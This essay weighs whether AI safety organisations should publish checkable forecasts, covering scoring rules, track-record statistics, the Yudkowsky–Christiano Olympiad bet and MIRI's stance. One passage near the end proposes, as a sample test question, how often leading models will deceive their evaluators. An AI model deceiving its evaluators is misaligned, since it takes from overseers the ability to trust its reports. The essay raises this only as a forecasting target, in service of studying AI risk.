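# Should AI Safety Organisations Publish Checkable Forecasts? Accountability, Reputation and Comparative Advantage

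## What a legible public forecast is, and how the dispute began

An AI safety organisation is a non-profit research group, evaluator or advocacy body that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of what these organisations tell the public is about the future, such as when AI systems will match human experts and how fast they will improve afterwards. Some publish such claims with dates and probabilities, so that anyone can check their accuracy later. The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, does this several times a year. Others decline to, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. MIRI warns that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods, but will not say when it expects such AI to arrive.

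People in the field disagree about whether more organisations should publish forecasts. Supporters think that a group asking governments and donors to act on its view of the future ought to let them check that view. Opponents answer that staff time is scarce, that specialists forecast better, and that critics will remember the forecasts an organisation gets wrong. The dispute took its present form in 2021 and 2022, when a handful of researchers and forecasters argued over what counts as a forecasting record.

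### Four conditions

A legible forecast is one that its author records in advance, with a date, a probability or range, and a way for outsiders to check whether it came true. The idea draws heavily on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous amateur forecaster. Jotto999 wrote that anyone who wants credit as a forecaster must register forecasts beforehand, word them clearly enough that people agree afterwards whether the event happened, put numbers on them, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

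A single forecast can meet all of these conditions except the last, which requires a track record of many forecasts. A track record is the full set of a forecaster's resolved forecasts, including the failures. A forecasting question is resolved when it is settled as true or false by its stated test. An organisation can therefore publish a legible forecast tomorrow and still have no track record for years.

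Jotto999 had in mind the kind of television finance pundit who keeps warning of a recession, adds that nobody can time recessions, and claims credit whenever the market drops. No outcome can prove such a pundit wrong. "AI will soon be dangerous" has the same defect. Its author may well have said it in advance, but critics can never show that it is false, because "soon" has no deadline and "dangerous" has no threshold. Nobody can score the statement, even though it may be true and may even be the most important thing its author has to say.

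A scenario with dates is easier to check. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the coming years period by period, trying to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" so that people could later judge who had been right. Readers can compare each claim with events, but they usually aren't given a probability for each one, and the probability of the whole story is bound to be small. Ten independent claims, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed hypothesis is worth having even if it is improbable. Readers can therefore assess how closely a scenario matched reality, but they have to judge which claims matter and how much.

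A forecast of "50% by 2030" that doesn't define the event is nearly useless for checking, though its number and date make it look much more rigorous than a story. In 2030 the forecaster and the critics can each pick the definition that suits them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in reply to Jotto999. He said that many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, are ambiguous by at least a few years, and that he could easily imagine someone arguing in 2022 that AGI had already arrived. Jotto999 had heard several people in the field insist that AGI's arrival would be too dramatic for anyone to dispute, and considered this wildly overconfident.

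A forecast can also be ambiguous because it leaves a condition unstated. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming that they did not. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but if a government does intervene, the condition won't have been met, and nobody will be able to tell from a missed date whether the forecasters were wrong.

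A fully specified question leaves much less room for dispute. Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities for future events and are scored on them, has long carried questions on general AI. One proposed criterion for such a question was that a machine pass as human at least once in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio, with judges instructed to ask hard questions to unmask it. If the question also has a closing date and a named source for the result, and the forecaster gives a probability of, say, 60%, strangers can agree on how the forecast turned out.

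A checkable forecast may settle the wrong question. Donald Hobson, who also replied to Jotto999, imagined someone in 1970 predicting that future progress would come in computers and not in rockets. That person was plainly right, but even in hindsight it is hard to write an objective test of the prediction that could not go wrong on a technicality. Jotto999 suggested a basket of questions that test the claim in different ways: the share of economic output that comes from computing versus rocketry, the number of people who own a computer versus the number who have flown in a rocket, and the falling price of a calculation versus the falling price of lifting a kilogram into space. This is a good answer, but Jotto999 granted that it is laborious and that people had struggled for years to write good questions about AI timelines.

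### Scores, modes and medians

Numerical forecasts can be scored, and a score has to capture both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

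The most common measure that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90%, 60% and 20% to three events, and only the first happens. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and their squares, 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, average about 0.14. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. One who knows only that such events happen a third of the time, and says 33% for each, scores 0.22. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these three questions but does not distinguish the event that happened from the two that did not.

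Squaring the gap means that forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. If they believe the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Without the square, the same person would do best by exaggerating to 100%. Statisticians call a scoring method that rewards accurate reporting of beliefs in this way a proper scoring rule.

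A Brier score means little in isolation, because anyone can score well on easy questions. Jotto999 recommended comparing a forecaster with the Metaculus community on the same questions at the time the forecaster answered, because someone who answers just before a question closes knows more than someone who answered a year earlier.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach some level of ability. People usually reduce it to one date, commonly either the mode, which is the single most likely date, or the median, which is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives 10% to that year, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. AI timelines tend to have this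 lopsided shape because the event cannot happen earlier than today but may not happen for a very long time.

In January 2026 AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere that compared 2027, the authors' old modal year, with the output of a new model running on median settings. The settings were Lifland's, but the articles presented the result as the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's lead author. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, less than the headlines suggested. The authors took some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently. A forecast can meet every formal condition and still mislead people if its author does not say whether the headline number is a mode, a median or another summary of the distribution.

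### The quarrel of 2021 and 2022

In the autumn of 2021 Christiano had a long written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known person warning about AI. Christiano expected AI to speed up the economy visibly and fairly smoothly, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected life to go on more or less as usual until the world suddenly ended. He also criticised Christiano for reasoning from the history of other technologies, in which huge jumps are rare. Yudkowsky thought the history of bridges and steamships had no bearing on AI, and that people who reasoned this way had been surprised by AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind that beat a world champion in 2016.

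Christiano responded by asking for bets. If his way of thinking was so bad, he ought to lose money on some of them, and he offered to let Yudkowsky pick almost any quantity. He also suggested betting on breaks in measurable trends, the sources of AI profits, and future spending on AI. Yudkowsky thought they would both forecast the next few years by extending the same trend lines, so their numbers would be too similar to bet on. Their main disagreement was about what would happen later, close to AGI. Christiano said his own picture of AGI rested on beliefs that also bore on ordinary near-term questions, and that if Yudkowsky's did not, nobody could test it until very late. They eventually agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano expected its result to be mostly noise.

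Yudkowsky did claim a looser kind of record. He thought that events had favoured his side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He also told Christiano that a bet wasn't necessary, and that Christiano could start earning reputation by writing down what he thought was "bold and predictable about the next 5 years".

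In April 2022, the Metaculus community's expected date for a weak form of general AI moved about five years earlier. On Twitter, Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" when a better reasoner would have made the same update years before, and wondered whether it might be saner to forecast what the community's forecast would be in three years. In May, DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could play video games, caption images and hold a conversation, and the date moved earlier by about as much again, though Yudkowsky said he had not updated at all.

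Jotto999 published the post on 20 May, complaining that Yudkowsky disparaged people who had exposed themselves to scoring while having no scorable record of his own. He could have drawn his probability curve on the question page with a few drags of a slider and posted a screenshot. Yudkowsky had by then made bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Christiano, and Jotto999 gave him credit for both (the second only after a reader pointed it out), but two bets do not amount to a track record. Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky "claimed" a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had made no such claim in any of the quoted remarks, and Jotto999 struck the word out and wrote "implied".

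Yudkowsky answered in the comments that his April question had been an implicit prediction that the Metaculus date would move again within three years. It moved within a month, and he counted this as a successful advance prediction. Two of the replies show why the four conditions exist. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question or, more likely, everybody would have forgotten the tweet. A user called artifex added that the prediction was too easy to deserve credit, because the site's date for general AI varies so much that most forecasters would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. The community's date later moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and then back to March 2038, which supports artifex's point.

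The Hanson debate was just as hard to use as evidence. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall, particularly on how far AI could go and on the power of general-purpose methods. He also thought that Yudkowsky's picture of a handful of people taking over the world with AI looked worse than ever, now that AI projects cost billions. Zack Davis pointed to a clear miss by Hanson, who had expected machines to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, well before they could use ordinary human writing. But Davis added that judging afterwards whose worldview made events less surprising is subjective, and almost as easy to rationalise as the worldview itself.

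The episode also showed a problem with legible forecasting. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the Metaculus question, explained why Gato had moved him from 2034 to 2026. He had mainly doubted that anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game-playing in a single system, as the question required, and DeepMind had now done so. At least part of the drop that Yudkowsky read as a slow-witted reaction to AI progress therefore came from the question's specific requirements. This is an example of Hobson's worry about rockets and computers.

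Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, offered the main defence. He argued that saying one Metaculus estimate is wrong does not amount to claiming that one could beat Metaculus on arbitrary questions, let alone time AGI precisely. A physicist can think a community forecast about physics is mistaken without topping the site's leaderboard. Bensinger conceded that Yudkowsky should not get much public credit for a view he had never quantified, and that observers should shift their opinion of him only a little. Another commenter, adamShimi, went further and argued that a person can hold a distribution so hard to compute that they can honestly draw qualitative conclusions from it but not give a number. Bensinger also shared and endorsed points from Elizabeth van Nostrand that come close to reconciling the two sides. She argued that precise forecasting works only for a small subset of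 problems, often not the most important ones, but is much harder to fake than any other kind.

Bensinger's point is logically correct, but it covers only the claim that the Metaculus date was too late. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had repeatedly said he predicts better than other people, and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. To support a claim of having been years ahead of everyone else, a forecaster needs to show both sets of numbers. As Jotto999 kept repeating, great uncertainty is no excuse for leaving them out, because an uncertain forecaster can give a wide probability distribution.

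In the same thread, Kokotajlo said he believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus. He also said that he had hardly any track record, and that it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him until he had one.

### Who publishes what in 2026

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which now publishes more dated forecasts than any other safety organisation. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) set out a tentative plan for quarterly revisions. The group's posts since then include an August update, and a February post graded its own earlier predictions.

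By contrast, MIRI's leaders treat the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares distinguish such calls from easy ones. They note that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years.

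METR, which tests what leading AI models can do, is best known for measurements, such as the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and capability, and maintains an index that combines many benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project uses data from METR and Epoch AI in its own model. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly gathers and reports forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for top accuracy in past tournaments).

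These organisations differ on three decisions that are often treated as one. The first is whether to forecast at all. Abstaining is harder than it sounds, because a group that chooses a five-year research programme over a six-month campaign has already assumed something about timing. In a passage that Jotto999 quoted, Yudkowsky declined to name years, partly out of concern for other people's mental health, and then acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

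An organisation can make forecasts without publishing them. It can record dated probabilities in an internal document, score them every year and learn from the results. This keeps most of the benefit to its own planning and avoids headlines about the forecasts, but gives outsiders nothing to check.

An organisation can publish forecasts under its own name or under the names of individual forecasters. Pieces in MIRI's Single Author Series give the views of their named authors, not necessarily those of the institute. The AI Futures Project likewise publishes numerical forecasts under individual names. Its records show that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035, although the two share a model and a research programme. A single organisational forecast of 2033, roughly midway between them, would have represented neither view, and readers could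 not have learned from the outcome which of the two forecasters to trust.

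## What a forecasting record can show about an organisation

When an organisation has made only a few forecasts, luck can easily make it look more or less skilled than it is. How much a record shows depends mainly on how many independent questions it contains and how far apart the competing forecasts were. A record long enough to reveal gross overconfidence may still be far too short to show which of two sensible organisations forecasts better.

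### Checking calibration

Suppose an organisation gives an 80% probability to each of *n* independent events and is perfectly calibrated. On average 80% of the events will happen, but the actual share will vary with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*). It will fall within one standard error of 80% about two thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. The standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 forecasts and about 9 for 20, so a perfectly calibrated organisation with 20 forecasts could easily see either 14 or 18 of the events happen.

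An overconfident organisation can also pass the test by luck. If the events it rates at 80% happen 70% of the time, it has about a 24% chance of getting 16 or more hits out of 20, which would match or exceed its stated 80%. With 100 forecasts, its chance of getting 80 or more hits is under 2%.

Few organisations have 100 resolved forecasts made at 80% probability. Their forecasts usually range from 5% to 95%, with only a handful at each level. A group that resolves 20 questions a year needs five years to reach 100 across all levels. By then some of its forecasters will have left, so outsiders would be judging the current staff partly on their predecessors' work.

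Luck matters even more when outsiders pick the best record from many. Suppose 20 organisations each publish ten forecasts at 80%, all for independent events that really happen 60% of the time. Each organisation has only about a 5% chance of getting nine or more right, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one will, and journalists and donors will probably hear about that one.

### Telling two forecasters apart

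A likelihood ratio compares two forecasters on a question. It is the probability that one gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability that the other gave to it. If the first says 80% and the second says 60%, and the event happens, the ratio is 80/60, or 1.33 to 1 in favour of the first. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 40/20, or 2 to 1 in favour of the second. The ratios multiply across independent questions.

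Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and expresses the evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and evidence of 100 to 1 is about 6.6 bits. If the first forecaster's probability *p* is correct and the rival says *q*, the average evidence per question in favour of the first forecaster, called the expected log-likelihood ratio, is

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

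If one forecaster gives 80% and another gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, each question provides on average 0.8 × 0.415 − 0.2 × 1, or about 0.13 bits, of evidence in favour of the first forecaster. Evidence of 100 to 1 is about 6.6 bits, so it takes about 50 questions.

| Correct forecast | Rival's forecast | Average bits per question | Questions for 100-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
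| 80% | 60% | 0.13 | 50 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.010 | 660 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.050 | 130 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.041 | 160 |

Fifty questions are enough only on average. After 50 questions, the evidence would favour the better forecaster by between 6 to 1 and 1,500 to 1 in about two thirds of cases, and it would favour the worse forecaster in about 6%. A 20-point gap on every question is also unusually wide. Two competent organisations that read the same research will often be within five points of each other, and it would then take hundreds of questions to tell which forecasts better.

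These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. If an organisation forecasts six benchmark scores for the end of December, one strong model released in November could push all six above its estimates. The organisation would then have made one mistake about the pace of progress, but a simple tally would count it six times.

By a standard approximation, *n* questions with an average correlation of ρ between their outcomes give about as much information about a hit rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 questions give less information than five independent ones, and the standard error in the calibration example rises from 4 points to 18. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would give no more information than five independent ones. An organisation can reduce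 the correlation by spreading its questions over several years and over subjects such as regulation, chip supply and company revenue, but some of those questions will have little to do with the claims for which it wants to be trusted.

### The Olympiad bet

The one bet that Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on shows how little a single result can prove. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal there, under the time limits and similar conditions of an existing challenge to AI developers. Christiano gave this a probability below 8% and Yudkowsky one above 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. They staked credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

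Even these terms could be read in different ways. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the contest. On the play-money betting site Manifold, traders on the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether it would count for the bet if a newer model solved the 2024 problems without ever having seen them. Christiano told them that by then he would judge only on the 2025 contest. He also explained there that the end of 2025 had come up early in the conversation, before he had looked at problems and medal thresholds.

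In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered and had its results certified by the IMO, while OpenAI evaluated its own model on the same problems. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* said the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. A later comment under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold question had resolved "yes", with Christiano confirming the result.

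Yudkowsky therefore won, and the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI should now give Yudkowsky at most a two-thirds chance. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit of evidence. Before the result was known, the bet would on average have provided only 0.04 or 0.05 bits in favour of whichever of them was right. They would have needed well over a hundred independent bets like it to reach a ratio of 100 to 1.

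Even 2 to 1 is probably too high. One commenter thought a ratio of about 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, but spectators wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. He had written beforehand that the result would be little evidence about his habit of extrapolating trends, because this area had almost no trend to extrapolate.

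How good Yudkowsky's forecast looks also depends on whose forecast it is compared with. He did better than Christiano on this question but worse than Manifold, a thinly traded play-money market. An early trader there described betting the probability down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% gave the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that Yudkowsky's 16% did.

Christiano would have done better on a slightly different question about the same contest. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to luck in the choice of problems, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and had invited Yudkowsky to bet on that too.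 If Yudkowsky had accepted at 8%, Christiano would have gained a small fraction of a bit.

A tally of wins and losses is an even worse guide than a likelihood ratio, because it ignores the odds. One commenter on Jotto999's post found two other bets by Yudkowsky in a public registry, both of which he had lost. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had staked 1 against his opponent's 20 in one of them. Such a bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above about 5%, and most people who take it sensibly will lose.

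The Olympiad bet was probably more useful to Christiano than to people trying to rank the two men. He had said in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Writing this down made it harder for him to explain the result away.

### Rare events

Many safety organisations exist because of events they hope will never happen, and forecasts of such events are the hardest to score. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of a certain kind of catastrophe at 2%, another puts it at 0.2%, and the first is right. The expected evidence is about 0.04 bits a year, so it would take about 160 years for the record to favour the first group's forecast by 100 to 1.

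Most of that evidence would come from the few years in which a catastrophe happened. Each of those years provides 3.3 bits of evidence for the group that said 2%, while each quiet year provides about 0.026 bits for the group that said 0.2%. Even if the true annual risk is 2%, there is a 36% chance that fifty years will pass without a catastrophe. The record would then favour the wrong group by about 2.5 to 1.

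Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, described the same problem in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023). If a pandemic or similar disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 50 years. Until one happens, forecasters who correctly say 2% will have worse records than those who say roughly zero.

The Brier score barely corrects this even after the disaster. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, a forecaster who always said 2% has an average score of 0.0196, and one who always said zero has 0.0200, even though the second ruled out a pandemic. A logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, separates them much better. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for saying zero is infinite. When the catastrophe comes, the penalty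 is 9.0 bits for a forecaster who said 0.2% and 5.6 bits for one who said 2%.

An organisation that warns of rare disasters should therefore prefer a logarithmic score, but no scoring rule can make up for having few disasters to score. Sempere adds that some of the most important questions about AI resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. A forecast of high risk may also lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes the forecast look wrong. The forecaster can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts, but nobody can resolve that question once someone does act. Forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as security breaches, would produce evidence sooner, but the organisation would then have to show that these events are a good guide to the larger disaster.

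### From short questions to long ones

The same difficulty affects any organisation that hopes to earn trust in its long-range claims by doing well on short-range questions. The best evidence on short-range skill comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. This is a large and useful advantage, but the tournament's questions didn't cover much longer periods. In earlier research, Tetlock had found that expert accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

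Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, looked much further ahead, using forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Sempere notes that the experts had a Brier score of 0.07 on 25-year questions, which "isn't terrible". That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events happened. If 8% of them happened, someone who said 8% every time would also score about 0.07 without showing any ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, which makes a low score easier to get. AI researchers disagree about whether AI will instead change quickly.

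*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a report by the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead. It concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, partly because many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. The lack of evidence that people can forecast decades ahead is therefore partly due to a lack of well-recorded attempts. Organisations that publish checkable long-range forecasts now would help fill this gap, although they would have to wait a long time for the results.

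Sempere gives several reasons to doubt that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and they can't repeat that cycle many times with 20-year questions. They may also learn habits that stop working over longer periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, which is a good rule for the next six months but may not be for the next 20 years. Forecasters who learned during a period of comparatively slow technological change may have adapted to that pace without noticing.

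Good short-range forecasters also disagree about the long run. Sempere says his group expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute selected for its study of existential risk. Readers who trust good short-range forecasters about the long run therefore still have to choose which ones to trust.

A record on short-term questions is limited evidence about long-term ones if the reader doubts that the skill carries over. Suppose a record makes it 100 to 1 that organisation A forecasts the next year of AI better than organisation B. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that this skill carries over to 20-year questions, and that otherwise the record is no evidence either way. The probability that A is better on the long questions is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 75%, which is only 3 to 1. A record of a million short questions would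 barely raise this probability, so beyond a certain point the reader needs evidence about whether the skill carries over.

How forecasters work may give some evidence of whether to trust their long-range forecasts. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu's review of predictions by well-known futurists. Luu found that those who applied one or two big ideas to everything generally did badly, whether or not the ideas were correct, and rarely examined their past errors seriously. The more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. A published record lets outsiders see whether an organisation learns from its mistakes too. If it explains why a forecast was wrong and changes its model, readers have a better reason to trust its long-range work than the score alone.

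Sempere considers weighting people's long-range AI forecasts by their accuracy on short-range ones. He calls this a "Faustian bargain", but thinks it may be worth accepting if the other ways of making sense of AI are bad enough. This weighting seems right for a reader who has to choose between two forecasters and knows only their short-range records, but the lack of a record is a poor reason to dismiss someone's detailed argument.

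### Predictable endings

MIRI's leaders have a more fundamental objection to this kind of test. They hold that the end of a process can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. An amateur playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is about one in a billion billion. On this view, a group could forecast next year's AI products badly and still be right that superintelligence would be fatal.

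The examples show that the principle is sound, but also that this kind of confidence usually comes from observing many past cases. Stockfish has beaten people in a huge number of games, and physicists have measured half-lives by watching enormous numbers of atoms decay. Nobody has watched the arrival of a superintelligence, so MIRI's confidence has to come mainly from theoretical argument. Such arguments can be good. People correctly concluded from watching birds that flying machines were possible, centuries before anyone could build one. But that conclusion was only about what was possible, and MIRI also predicts what will happen after superintelligence is built.

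Critics reply that a true theory of how AI development will end should still imply something about what happens along the way. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but their climate forecasts for 2100 commit them to forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and people would distrust them if they refused to give any. A chess amateur playing Stockfish can likewise predict that a second chess program will rate Stockfish's position as winning long before checkmate. The critics want MIRI to find some observable consequences of its own theory, not to predict arbitrary facts such as OpenAI's revenue next year.

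Probability theory partly supports the case for checkable forecasts. A person's confidence in a theory must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely each result is. If someone is 80% confident and would rise to 90% after an event that has a 50% chance of happening, they must fall to 70% if it doesn't happen. An organisation that says recent AI progress has made it more worried is therefore implying that some other course of events would have made it less worried. It could say in advance which events over the next few years would make it less worried.

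A defender of MIRI can answer that people also become more confident by thinking, as a mathematician can learn something from finding a proof without making any new observation. This is a fair point about MIRI's theoretical work, but it doesn't cover all of MIRI's views. Yudkowsky thought that events since 2008 had favoured his side of the debate with Hanson, and if events can support his view, future events can also count against it.

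A better defence is that MIRI's opponents may be making the same near-term predictions. If two theories give the same probability to every question that resolves before the very end, those questions provide no evidence between them, however many there are. In that case the optimists' theory is as untestable as MIRI's. Critics can still reject MIRI's theory because they find its arguments weak, but they can't count each uneventful year as evidence for their own view.

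The two sides can find out whether they agree about the near term only by comparing specific predictions. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named three developments that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world, and a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect the first at any scale, and didn't expect the third until after the world had faced the main danger. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but couldn't find good terms because Yudkowsky could win only shortly before the world ended. He also said that evidence seldom falsifies a worldview and more often weakens it modestly.

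The Forecasting Research Institute has searched for such questions more systematically, in a project that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, an essay that criticises forecasters for explaining too little of their reasoning, credits the project with listing the questions at the root of the disagreement and measuring how much of it those questions explain.

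MIRI could use the same method without becoming a general forecasting group, by looking for questions on which it differs sharply from named critics, such as how often leading models will deceive their evaluators on a fixed test two years from now. Large disagreements take far fewer questions to test than small ones. If MIRI said 60% where its critics said 20%, each question would yield about half a bit of evidence on average, and 12 to 14 independent questions would be enough for 100-to-1 evidence. If a serious search turned up no such questions, both sides would have to stop citing each year's AI news as support for their view of how AI will ultimately turn out.

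## Accountability and the trust of outsiders

People who want safety organisations to publish forecasts give four main reasons. Outsiders who can't follow the technical arguments need another way to judge whom to believe. Forecasters improve when somebody scores them. Published reasoning saves other people from repeating the work. And a group that asks the public to accept costly policies owes the public a way to check its claims. An organisation could accept any of these reasons and reject the rest. The evidence so far supports scoring forecasts more strongly than it supports doing so publicly.

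### What the arguments assume

Most government ministers and donors can't tell whether an argument about the goals of future AI systems is any good. They can instead look at the speaker's credentials, ask what other experts think, or check whether the speaker's earlier claims came true. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has said that someone with only ten hours to think about the risks of nanotechnology might sensibly spend most of them deciding whom to defer to.

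A forecasting record helps outsiders only if it is long enough to separate skill from luck, which few records are, and only if its questions bear on the claims they care about. The audience also has to reward accuracy. If officials prefer whoever sounds most certain, they will favour a group that is always confident but often wrong over one with a good record of 60% and 70% forecasts.

Critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm, and the agencies respond with reforms that are mostly for show. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called this "accountability ping-pong". They proposed that rival political camps agree on accuracy measures transparent enough to convince both sides that nobody had slanted the estimates. A safety organisation that writes, answers and resolves its own questions doesn't meet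 this standard, however honest it is. Its critics would need to accept the questions as fair beforehand.

An organisation can score its forecasts privately, so the claim that scoring improves forecasters supports publication only if publishing adds something. Perhaps staff take public scores more seriously, or managers find it harder to drop the exercise after a bad year.

The argument about sharing work mostly supports publishing explanations rather than numbers alone. In a LessWrong discussion of whether to keep talk of timelines private, one commenter listed the disadvantages of privacy. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about timelines if nobody outside has criticised their reasoning, and they may then choose less relevant research. Each has to rederive the same arguments and work out why others disagree. Groups find it harder to coordinate without common knowledge, meaning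 that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. AI researchers outside the safety field also have less reason to take it seriously. Publishing only "50% by 2033" would let everyone know the forecaster's position but would save others hardly any work.

The argument about costly policies is a moral one, so it could hold even if publishing made nobody more accurate. But it assumes that the policy depends on the forecast. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, denies that hers does. She advocates an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wrote that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new timeline estimates make no difference to anyone with a strong policy to promote. She accepted that other policies depend more on dates, and that a good estimate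 can be worth making.

Elmore is right that a campaigner for a pause doesn't need to choose between 2029 and 2033. But "too high and too close" is already a claim about probability and time. If everyone knew that dangerous AI was at least 60 years away, few people would support halting its development now. Instead of a precise median, a group in this position could reasonably publish a lower limit on the probability, such as "at least a 10% chance by 2035", and state what would make it withdraw the claim.

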